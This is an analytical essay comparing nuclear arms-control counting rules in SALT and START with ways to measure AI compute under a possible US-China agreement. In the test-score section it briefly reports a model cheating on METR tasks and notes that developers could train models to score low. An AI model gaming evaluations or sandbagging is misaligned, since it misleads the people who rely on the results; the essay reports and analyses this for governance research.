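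Later writers used "crisis stability" to mean low incentives to strike first in a crisis, and "arms-race stability" to mean low incentives to build more weapons. "Strategic stability" usually means both. "First-strike stability" is the narrow, technical part of crisis stability that depends on the weapons.

American officials had already tried to quantify stability. A top-secret paper, *Stability* (1958), used a mathematical model of surprise and retaliatory attacks between missile forces to judge inspection proposals.

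### The exchange ratio

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, all on missiles in silos, and two warheads aimed at the same silo have a combined 80 percent chance of destroying it. The table compares a strike when both countries have ten-warhead missiles with a strike when both have single-warhead missiles.

| | Ten warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on each side | 100 | 1,000 |
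| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 1,000 |
| Missiles it destroys | 80 | 400 |
| Attacker's warheads left | 800 | 0 |
| Victim's warheads left | 200 | 600 |

An attacker with ten-warhead missiles destroys four missiles for each one it fires. An attacker with single-warhead missiles uses its whole force to destroy 400 missiles and has none left against the other side's remaining 600. The two countries in each pair have equal numbers of warheads, but only the pair with ten-warhead missiles has a reason to strike first.

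The number of missiles destroyed for each one fired is *m* × *P* ÷ *n*, where *m* is the number of warheads on each attacking missile, *n* is the number aimed at each silo and *P* is their combined chance of destroying it. Here the attacker destroys more missiles than it fires if each of its missiles carries more than 2.5 warheads.

If the result is counted in warheads, it depends instead on how many warheads each of the victim's missiles carries. A country with single-warhead missiles could fire 200 of them at the force of ten-warhead missiles and destroy 800 warheads. If the country with ten-warhead missiles attacked the other, it would use 1,000 warheads to destroy 400. A government can therefore make its silos a poor target by taking warheads off its own missiles, whatever the other side does.

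Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, an essay from the early 1980s, proposed that the United States stop deploying MIRVed land missiles after about 1990, even without Soviet agreement, and move to single-warhead missiles, most of them mobile. The size of the new force would depend on the number of Soviet warheads. If Moscow agreed, both sides would start dismantling their land-based MIRVs in 1990.

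### Putting a price on the wrong weapons

The simplest measure built on this reasoning divides one side's warheads by the number of silos they would have to hit. *Key Issues for the Strategic Offensive Force Reduction Portion* (Warner, Kent and DeValk, 1985) listed 6,418 Soviet ICBM warheads and 1,017 American ICBMs, or about six warheads per silo. The United States had 2,117 ICBM warheads for 1,396 Soviet missiles, or about one and a half per silo. Adding submarine warheads raises the ratios to about nine for the Soviet Union and almost six for the United States, although most American submarine warheads were still too inaccurate to destroy silos.

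The build-down proposal of 1983 was meant to change the ratio gradually. Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn wanted each country to retire two old warheads for every new one it deployed. In October, Reagan added a version to the American position in START that set a different rate for each kind of weapon. Each country would retire two old warheads for every new one on a MIRVed land missile, three for every two new ones on submarines, and one for every new single-warhead land missile.

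At those rates, a country would have had to retire 2,000 old warheads to deploy 1,000 new ones on 100 ten-warhead MX missiles, but only 1,000 to deploy them on small single-warhead missiles. The rates encouraged both sides to choose safer weapons, but they were harder on a country that planned to put its new warheads on land, as the Soviet Union did. They also penalized replacing old missiles, even though a new missile might survive an attack better.

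The Soviet delegation walked out of START two months later. Reagan had changed the American position in return for votes in Congress for the MX missile, but *Negotiating Primacy* calls those changes mostly cosmetic.

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He and his colleagues proposed a different unit, the strategic weapon station, which was a weighted mix of a missile's throw-weight and the number of warheads it carried. For example, a missile's count could be the average of its warheads and its throw-weight divided by 400 kilograms. An SS-18 has ten warheads and its throw-weight gives 22, so it would count as 16 stations, while a Minuteman III would count as about three. If the Soviet Union took five warheads off the SS-18, it would still count as 13.5. A country would therefore get less credit than under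 a simple warhead count for removing warheads that it could later put back.

The Soviet missile force of 1986 was 2.8 times the size of the American one by throw-weight and 1.2 times by warheads. With the weights in this example, it would be 1.8 times. Kent and his colleagues thought that a smaller initial gap would make a compromise easier. They expressed the gap in American bombers armed with cruise missiles, counting each one as equal to an SS-18. The gap equaled 460 bombers by throw-weight alone and 220 by their composite measure. The United States had 263 heavy bombers, of which 98 carried cruise missiles. They concluded that Washington could not expect large cuts in Soviet missiles unless it accepted real limits on the growth of its own bomber force.

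Kent's group kept throw-weight in the measure because it also determined how much ground an attacker could blanket with explosions. If the United States spread several hundred warheads on hardened vehicles over 10,000 square miles, the Soviet Union would need about 250 SS-18s to threaten them. Attacking a few hundred missiles hidden among 500 very hard silos would take about as many. A ceiling on throw-weight would therefore prevent the Soviet Union from attacking everything at once, even if it could destroy any one part of the American force. START I's ceiling of 3,600 metric tons would have allowed one of these two attacks but not both, though the United States built neither system.

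### The first-strike stability index

Ratios of warheads to silos leave out submarines at sea and bombers that have already taken off. Kent and David Thaler, also at RAND, tried to measure whole forces with a single number. Their *First-Strike Stability* defines stability as neither superpower thinking that the other has a motive to strike first. This is close to Schelling and Halperin's worry, because each government's fear comes from believing that the other is tempted to strike.

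The calculation starts with each side's weapons, how many are on alert or at sea, and how likely an attacking warhead is to destroy its target. According to Warner and colleagues, 55 to 60 percent of American missile submarines were normally at sea in 1986. Together with the bombers on alert, they carried over 4,000 warheads that a surprise attack could not have reached.

The next step is to estimate how much damage the weapons left on each side could do, and to turn the damage into a cost. In a simple form, the cost to a country is

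*C* = *D*(own) + *λ* × (1 − *D*(other))

where *D* is the share of what each country values that the war destroys. The weight *λ* says how much a government minds failing to damage its enemy, compared with being damaged itself. The analyst works out this cost for each country twice, once if it strikes first and once if it strikes second. The index multiplies the two ratios:

Index = (*C*(first) ÷ *C*(second)) for the United States × (*C*(first) ÷ *C*(second)) for the Soviet Union

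An index of 1 means that neither side would save anything by striking first. The closer it gets to zero, the stronger the temptation.

For the ten-warhead forces in the table, a first strike leaves the attacker with 800 warheads and the victim with 200. Assume that 200 warheads destroy half of what a country values and each further 200 destroy half of what remains. With *λ* at 0.3, the cost of striking first is then 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.06, or 0.52, and the cost of striking second is 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 1.09. The ratio of the two costs is 0.48 for each country, so the index is 0.23.

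If each side halves its force to 50 missiles with 500 warheads, the attacker fires ten missiles and destroys 40. It has 400 warheads left against the victim's 100, and the index falls to 0.15. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) reported the same effect for the real forces. Cuts alone did little for stability and could make it worse, because the types of weapon mattered more than the number. They also found no undue instability in the forces of the time, a few years after the public alarm about the window of vulnerability.

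With 1,000 single-warhead missiles on each side, an attacker gains nothing by aiming at silos. Each country loses about 97 percent of what it values no matter who fires first, so the index is 1, a perfect score, even though the war would destroy both countries. The index measures only the difference between striking first and striking second, so a government that wanted to limit the damage of a war would need another measure.

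The result also depends on guesses about what Soviet leaders valued and how much they would mind leaving American cities standing. Paul Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, took up the harder problem of how leaders might decide. Two governments with an index near 1 could still blunder into nuclear war if their warning systems failed or a conventional war went badly for one of them. The index also left out Britain, France and China.

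### The weights inside START I

START I's sublimits worked as rough weights, although the treaty did not use an index. It allowed each side up to 1,540 attributed warheads on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones, but set no separate limit for warheads on submarine missiles.

Heavy missiles were the clearest case for weighting. The limit of 1,540 warheads on these missiles allowed ten on each of 154 SS-18s, half the Soviet SS-18 force. Gorbachev agreed to cut that force in half at Reykjavik in 1986. Before that, Washington had also asked for a limit of 3,000 to 3,300 on all ICBM warheads. Moscow had offered a rule that no part of either side's force could hold more than 60 percent of its warheads, which would have allowed 3,600 on ICBMs. State Department officials decided they could do without a limit on all ICBM warheads once they had the limit on heavy missiles.

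The sublimit on mobile missiles is difficult to justify on Schelling and Halperin's terms. A missile on a truck is hard to find, so its owner has less reason to launch it early in a crisis. The United States initially wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because it could not easily verify how many there were, although it planned to build some itself. American officials admitted privately that mobile missiles were potentially much more survivable than those in silos. They also complained that the United States had no effective way to target them, but that difficulty is a reason to call the missiles stabilising.

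The two sides settled on 1,100 warheads after the Soviet Union proposed 1,600 and American officials talked of 500 to 700. No more than ten missiles could share a base area of five square kilometres, and they could disperse over a much larger area only after notifying the other side. These rules made the missiles easier to count but also easier to find and attack.

In June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev promised further talks to improve the survivability of both forces, remove incentives for a first strike and settle the relation between offensive and defensive weapons. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) calls this the two countries' first agreed use of "strategic stability" and links the term closely to first-strike stability. The phrase had appeared in a January 1985 joint statement, but without an agreed meaning.

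### What START II required

Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed START II in Moscow on 3 January 1993. The treaty set limits in two phases. The first was due seven years after START I took effect, and the second by January 2003, or by the end of 2000 if the two governments agreed on American help with the dismantling.

| Attributed warheads, each side | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
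| All deployed warheads | 3,800–4,250 | 3,000–3,500 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,700–1,750 |
| On MIRVed ICBMs | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

START II applied the logic of the exchange ratio fully by limiting each land-based missile on both sides to one warhead from 2003. Bombers were to be counted by the number of weapons they were actually equipped to carry.

According to the White House's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), the United States would have to give up the Peacekeeper and cut its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each. The United States planned to meet the submarine limit by keeping 18 Trident submarines and reducing each of their missiles from eight warheads to four. Russia would have to destroy every SS-18 and its canister, though it could instead use the missiles to launch satellites.

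Russia won two exceptions, partly because it was worried about the cost of moving to single-warhead missiles. It could keep 105 of its 170 SS-19s in their silos if it cut each from six warheads to one. The ordinary rules allowed a country to take no more than four warheads off a missile, so the negotiators wrote a special clause to permit five. Russia could also convert 90 of the 154 SS-18 silos that START I left it, as long as it used them only for a small single-warhead missile of the SS-25 type. It had to pour concrete five metres deep in the bottom of each converted silo and fit a ring near the top too narrow for an SS-18. It had to destroy the other 64 silos.

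### Why Russia thought it unequal

START II gave both countries the same ceilings but banned the weapons on which Russia depended most. Russia could put 1,000 land-based warheads on 100 SS-18s, but under the treaty it would need 1,000 missiles to carry them. The two exceptions covered 195 of these, and the rest would have to be mobile SS-25s or new missiles paid for by a bankrupt government. The United States could meet most of its obligations by taking warheads off missiles it already meant to keep.

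Many Russians also objected that the United States could quickly put far more warheads back on its missiles than Russia could. START II dropped START I's requirement to destroy a missile's old warhead platform after a large reduction in its warheads. If the treaty collapsed, the United States could add four warheads to each of its 432 Trident missiles and two to each of 500 Minuteman IIIs, or 2,728 in all. Russia could return 525 to its SS-19s, plus any it had removed from its submarine missiles.

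The exchange ratio was also less reassuring for Russia than the Americans suggested. If Russia used both exceptions and converted no other silos, it would have 195 missiles in silos. The United States could have up to 1,750 submarine warheads, about nine for each. Attacking every silo with two warheads would use 390 warheads to destroy about 156, an unfavorable ratio, but the United States would still have 1,360 submarine warheads left. The Russian silos would therefore look safe judged by the exchange ratio, but not by the number of warheads per target.

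START II also had advantages for Russia. It set the first separate limit on submarine warheads, the strongest part of the American force, and halved the warhead load of every Trident. Some experts in the Soviet foreign ministry had supported the START concessions because they thought a force built on MIRVed missiles in silos was vulnerable and dangerous, and they wanted more mobile missiles and submarines. By their reasoning, START II would have forced Russia to fix this weakness, although Russia would still have had to find the money for replacements.

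### How START II died

The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament delayed, partly because of the cost and NATO's eastward expansion, and in 1997 the two governments agreed to move the final deadline to the end of 2007. Russia's lower house approved the treaty in April 2000 but tied it to the survival of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Senate never voted on the 1997 changes, so START II never took effect.

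The link to missile defence followed from Schelling and Halperin's reasoning. A defence that can stop 100 warheads makes little difference against a retaliation of 1,000 but halves one of 200. The fewer weapons Russia had, the more an American defence would matter after a first strike. Kent and Thaler had reached a similar result with their index in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990). They found that nationwide defences generally eroded first-strike stability, but thought a small system against accidental launches or third-country attacks might do no harm. The first phase of the American programme at the time seemed to them too large to qualify.

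The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. Neither the Moscow Treaty, signed three weeks earlier, nor the later New START banned MIRVed land missiles, so Russia kept its SS-18s and went on to deploy new MIRVed land missiles. The United States pursued single-warhead ICBMs on its own. As the Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes, the American nuclear policy review of 2010 justified removing the extra warheads as a way to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first".

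### Whose stability

Historians of arms control have usually treated strategic stability as a goal shared by both sides. In their account, American and Soviet negotiators learned from theorists like Schelling that they had a common interest in removing incentives to strike first, and START I put that interest into a treaty. The treaty's preamble supports this account, saying that the interests of both countries require "the strengthening of strategic stability".

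James Cameron disputes this in *Negotiating Primacy*, arguing that each government used the phrase to defend what it already wanted, and that Washington's version won because Moscow grew weaker. Before the mid-1970s, the phrase belonged to Americans who wanted both countries to give up dangerous weapons, including their own. Nixon did not use it in his speeches on SALT. Then Nitze and other critics applied it to the Soviet threat to Minuteman, and Reagan's officials took it over in 1982, under pressure from the nuclear freeze campaign. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal to put him "on the side of the Angels".

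Cameron compares the positions of 1985 with the treaty of 1991:

| Issue | United States, 1985 | Soviet Union, 1985 | START I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to missile defence | None | New limits required | None |
| Heavy ICBMs | Limit more strictly than other weapons | No special limits | Cut by half |
| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | Allow | Ban | Allowed at a discount |
| Long-range cruise missiles at sea | No limits | Ban | Separate declarations, high ceiling |
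| Mobile ICBMs | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with restrictions |

Moscow kept its position only on mobile missiles. The treaty cut the SS-18 force but left the United States free to make its submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. A Soviet general said the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan more bluntly, "We want to affect their force structure."

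This is strong evidence about motives but weaker evidence that the American argument was wrong. The arithmetic of ten warheads in one silo doesn't depend on the motives of whoever cites it, and Cameron accepts that the SS-18 was a legitimate target for a treaty meant to increase stability. He objects that Washington applied the test to one weapon at a time, asking whether it could survive, which suited American submarines, but saying little about whether it could also destroy silos. Schelling and Halperin had asked both questions. START II only partly fits his argument, because it put no limit on the accuracy of the Trident II but did require the United States to give up the Peacekeeper.

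Cameron also explains Soviet acceptance without relying on deception. Gorbachev knew the concessions were lopsided and complained that American ones were "just sunflower seeds". He thought a few weapons more or less did not matter as long as the Soviet Union could retaliate. He also needed to reduce military spending and, by 1991, needed Western money. Since New START, Russia has insisted that any new agreement also cover missile defences, space weapons and precise conventional weapons that could destroy its missiles. Cameron sees this as an attempt to recover what Gorbachev gave away.

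## What could be counted in AI: chips, training runs and test scores

An agreement to limit artificial intelligence would also need a unit that both sides could check. Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and they need more of these chips to run the finished model for users. This computing work, and the capacity to do it, is called compute. The United States and China could compare their AI strength by the number of chips, the electrical power of data centres, the number of calculations used to train a model, or the model's test scores. SALT counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, but of these four AI measures, only the power of large data centres can be estimated from space.

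### Chips

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into equivalents of one reference chip, the Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the usual method, which divides a chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, so a chip rated at twice the H100's speed counts as two H100s. Both speeds are for calculations on 8-bit numbers, a low precision common in AI work.

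The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

The Chinese figure depends heavily on smuggling, because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies that about 1.3 million were not smuggled. If that is right, China's total is between 1.6 and 2.9 million, or 8 to 15 percent of world sales. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from trade statistics that don't match. China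 recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Analysts can trace chips to owners more easily than to buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 percent of the chips. Counts are least certain for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) counted only verified Chinese systems and called the result a lower bound, because so little is public about China's computing infrastructure.

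A chip's rated speed leaves out its memory, its connections to other chips and the reliability of its software. Epoch AI considers the conversion approximate and most accurate for training, where raw speed usually matters most. In November 2026 it published an index for chips that run finished models, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute by rated speed, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns that the ratings may not reflect real performance. Huawei's output in 2026 is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

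Comparisons of official figures can also mislead if they ignore precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaflops in 2025, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, on 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Dividing one by the other gives 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate, but the result is meaningless because chips handle 32-bit numbers much more slowly. American export rules partly correct for this difference by using total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

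A national total also gives little information about who uses the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading American developers, together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million running at the end of 2025. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimates because renting them is generally legal.

### Power

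A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to put China's share of AI compute at about 11 percent measured in gigawatts, close to its share of chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the computing capacity of a single site, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that its first building was operating in June 2025 because the structure was complete and coloured streaks in the satellite image suggested that the cooling fans were turning. For later buildings they also looked for water vapour and parked cars. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, up from 19,000 in June 2025. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's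 Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Satellite images show the buildings but not the chips, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips by assuming that Huawei had filled about 76 percent of the racks, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. If every rack were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

Power is also a poor guide to compute when the two countries use different chips. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1,000 for a site using Nvidia's chips. An equal limit on megawatts would therefore allow a country that relied on Huawei's chips roughly half as much compute as one using Nvidia's. Ansari (2026) also points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of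 false alarms.

### Training runs

Governments have already used the size of a training run as a legal threshold. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report runs above a set size, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

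These rules relied on the developers' own figures. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check them. Outsiders can estimate the size of a run only when the developer publishes enough about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but confident estimates exist for only some models.

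Software that analyses a data centre's power use and network traffic has recognised training with 95 percent accuracy. Ansari notes that this was in cooperative settings, and that researchers have not systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. The H100 chip already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging rather than to resist tampering.

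Even a correct count of training compute would become less informative over time. Developers keep finding better methods and data, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a few years from now will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today. Developers can also get around a compute threshold by adapting an existing model, training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, or splitting a run among several data centres.

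### Test scores

Test scores come closest to measuring what an AI model can do, and anyone with access to the model can run the tests. But the same model can get very different scores on the same test. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks and handles the model's replies, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

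The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure because it comes from testing every company's model in the same way. The higher score may be a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, because OpenAI's customers can also use software built around the model. In a negotiation over a limit, the United States would have a reason to cite the lower score and China the higher one. A score of 99.9 percent also leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model.

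METR, an American research group, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The lowest, 11 hours, counted these attempts as failures, and the highest, more than 270 hours, counted them as successes. METR had said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

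Neither government could test a model that the other kept secret. If a treaty limited test scores, a developer would also have a reason to train its model to score low.

### What the draft agreements would count

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task). Their draft treaty of November 2025 counts computing operations and chips, not test scores. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

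The two limits support each other because a small group of chips takes a long time to complete a large run. The table assumes that the chips work at half their rated speed and that the developer can spread the job evenly across all of them, which is optimistic for the largest site.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
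| 16, the draft treaty's limit | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 10,000, about 10 megawatts | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 81,000, as at Horinger | 2 minutes | 3.4 hours | 34 hours |

An unmonitored group of 16 chips would need about a week to finish a training run that requires approval, and two years to finish a banned one. A large data centre could finish a banned run in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to watch it continuously. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first, and later replacing some of it with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

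The draft would ban even some training runs smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which could make AI more capable without larger runs. Inspectors would check compliance with the research restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, which is much less precise than counting chips.

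Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that finding hidden chips is the weakest part of such an agreement. They think an agreement could keep track of new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could shut any factory they could not track.

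Chips sold before the agreement are harder to count. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times lower. Governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and declarations by owners, and smaller sites leave less evidence of every kind. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, detecting hidden capacity fails before the other parts of enforcement do. Most of the eight proposals cover the supervision of known sites in more detail than the detection of hidden ones.

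Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI through hardware and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that reliably meter their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. By then, more companies may be able to make advanced chips, which would make new chips harder to track.

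Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, and that it would mean giving up the American lead in AI. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That estimate is hard to compare with the American lead in chips, about seven to one, because it measures the time gap between the best models, not the size of each country's industry.

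### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the Chinese and US governments had held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both.

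The United States and China did not agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the official texts, which announce a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American version and a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks concern superintelligence in the draft treaty's sense.

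On 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually make results easier to compare, but Bessent did not propose limits based on test scores.

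After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

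The Shenzhen meeting produced no limit on chips, power, training runs or models for either country. The United States restricts Chinese compute through its own export rules. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and they have ordered few. On 16 November, three days before the summit declaration, Washington tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

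## Which counting features an AI metric could reproduce

No AI limit is in force yet, so a comparison with SALT and START can only address which of their counting rules negotiators could copy.

| Nuclear feature | Nearest AI counterpart | Could an AI agreement copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible unit: the silo | Large data centres | Partly, above about 10 megawatts |
| Type rule | Each chip counted at its rated maximum | Yes |
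| Bomber discount | A lower count for chips that serve users | Partly |
| Boundary case: the Backfire | Consumer graphics cards, mixed-use data centres | Partly |
| Weapons left outside, with declarations | Algorithms, stolen or copied models | No |
| Caps on potential: warheads per missile, throw-weight | Capability gained from the same chips | No |
| Equal totals | Equal ceilings on chips | Partly |
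| Weighting for stability | Heavier counts for dangerous assets | No |
| Reassurance from an agreed count | An agreed number of chips | Probably not |

### Large data centres and silos

Large data centres are the most like silos because their cooling equipment makes them recognisable. Koopmanschap and Barten write that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 square metres but give off roughly 10 megawatts of heat, so a fairly small building needs cooling towers usually seen on much bigger ones. A site a tenth of that size can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. They cite recognition software that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones.

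Failing to detect one silo would have mattered little, since even a hidden SS-18 would have added only ten warheads to several thousand. But a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could, in little more than a day, finish a training run that the draft treaty bans. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

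Power supply might not expose the largest of these sites either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a government might be able to generate the electricity in secret. It also reports that the computing chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would have ten times as much computing capacity after five years but be no easier for satellites to find.

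### Counting each chip at its rated maximum

The type rule is the easiest feature to copy. Manufacturers publish the top speed of each chip model, and every chip of that model has the same design. Negotiators could assign each model a number, as START I assigned ten warheads to each SS-18, and count each chip at that number whether it was training an AI system, serving customers or sitting in a warehouse. They would first have to agree on the number format for measuring speed.

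The rule would overstate how much computing both countries actually do, because few chips run at full speed all day. Attributed warhead counts were overstated too. China would probably object more strongly than the United States, since Huawei's ratings may exceed what its chips achieve in practice. Beijing could ask for an allowance like the one Moscow won in START I's 40 percent rule.

An AI metric could instead measure what each chip does, much as New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. This would require tamper-resistant meters, which Ansari expects to take years to develop.

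### A discount for serving users

Bombers counted for less because they were slow, regardless of what they carried. An AI agreement might similarly give less weight to chips that run finished models for users than to chips that train new ones. But the same chips can often do both jobs, and their owner can switch them by loading different software.

A discount would be safer if it depended on a physical difference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while serving users requires much less communication between chips. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would restrict the connections between chips. A chip with slow connections would be the counterpart of SALT II's aircraft without a bomb bay. But developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would erode the difference.

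The assumption that serving users is safer than training models may not last either. Scher and colleagues point to newer models that improve their answers by computing more when they respond. They argue that if someone had already trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would have to control the chips that run it too. A discount for chips serving users would then mostly benefit the country with more of them, as the bomber discount benefited the country with more bombers.

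### Graphics cards and mixed-use centres

Gaming graphics cards do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, but with less memory and slower connections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, along with ordinary processors. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the computing needed for a given capability kept falling. They are not sure anyone could monitor them, and they think it would be wrong to try.

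Negotiators could copy the Backfire compromise by leaving graphics cards outside the limit in return for a promise not to assemble them into large clusters. But satellites could count Backfire bombers at their factory and airfields, whereas graphics cards go to millions of private owners, so the other side could check only for clusters large enough to notice.

Even a conspicuous building may not be an AI data centre. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Their steady demand for electricity looks much like a data centre's, as does that of an aluminium smelter or a paper mill. Inspectors could settle a dispute over a building, but only if the host let them in.

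### Algorithms and copied models

START I's totals excluded sea-launched cruise missiles, but these were few compared with the warheads that were counted. An AI count would leave out things that could matter more than anything it included. A training run produces a file that anyone with access can copy, so a country that stole one would get the benefit of the run without using any of the computing that an AI treaty limited. Training methods also spread between countries through publications, people and spying.

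In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower six months behind the leading country. Learning from the leader initially supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress, and its own research supplies the rest. If the leader stops, halving the rate at which the follower learns from it delays catching up by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's own research capacity delays it by only 1.3 months. These figures are rough, since Gan fitted them to a scenario and did not measure them, but they suggest that a limit on chips alone would miss most of what keeps a follower close.

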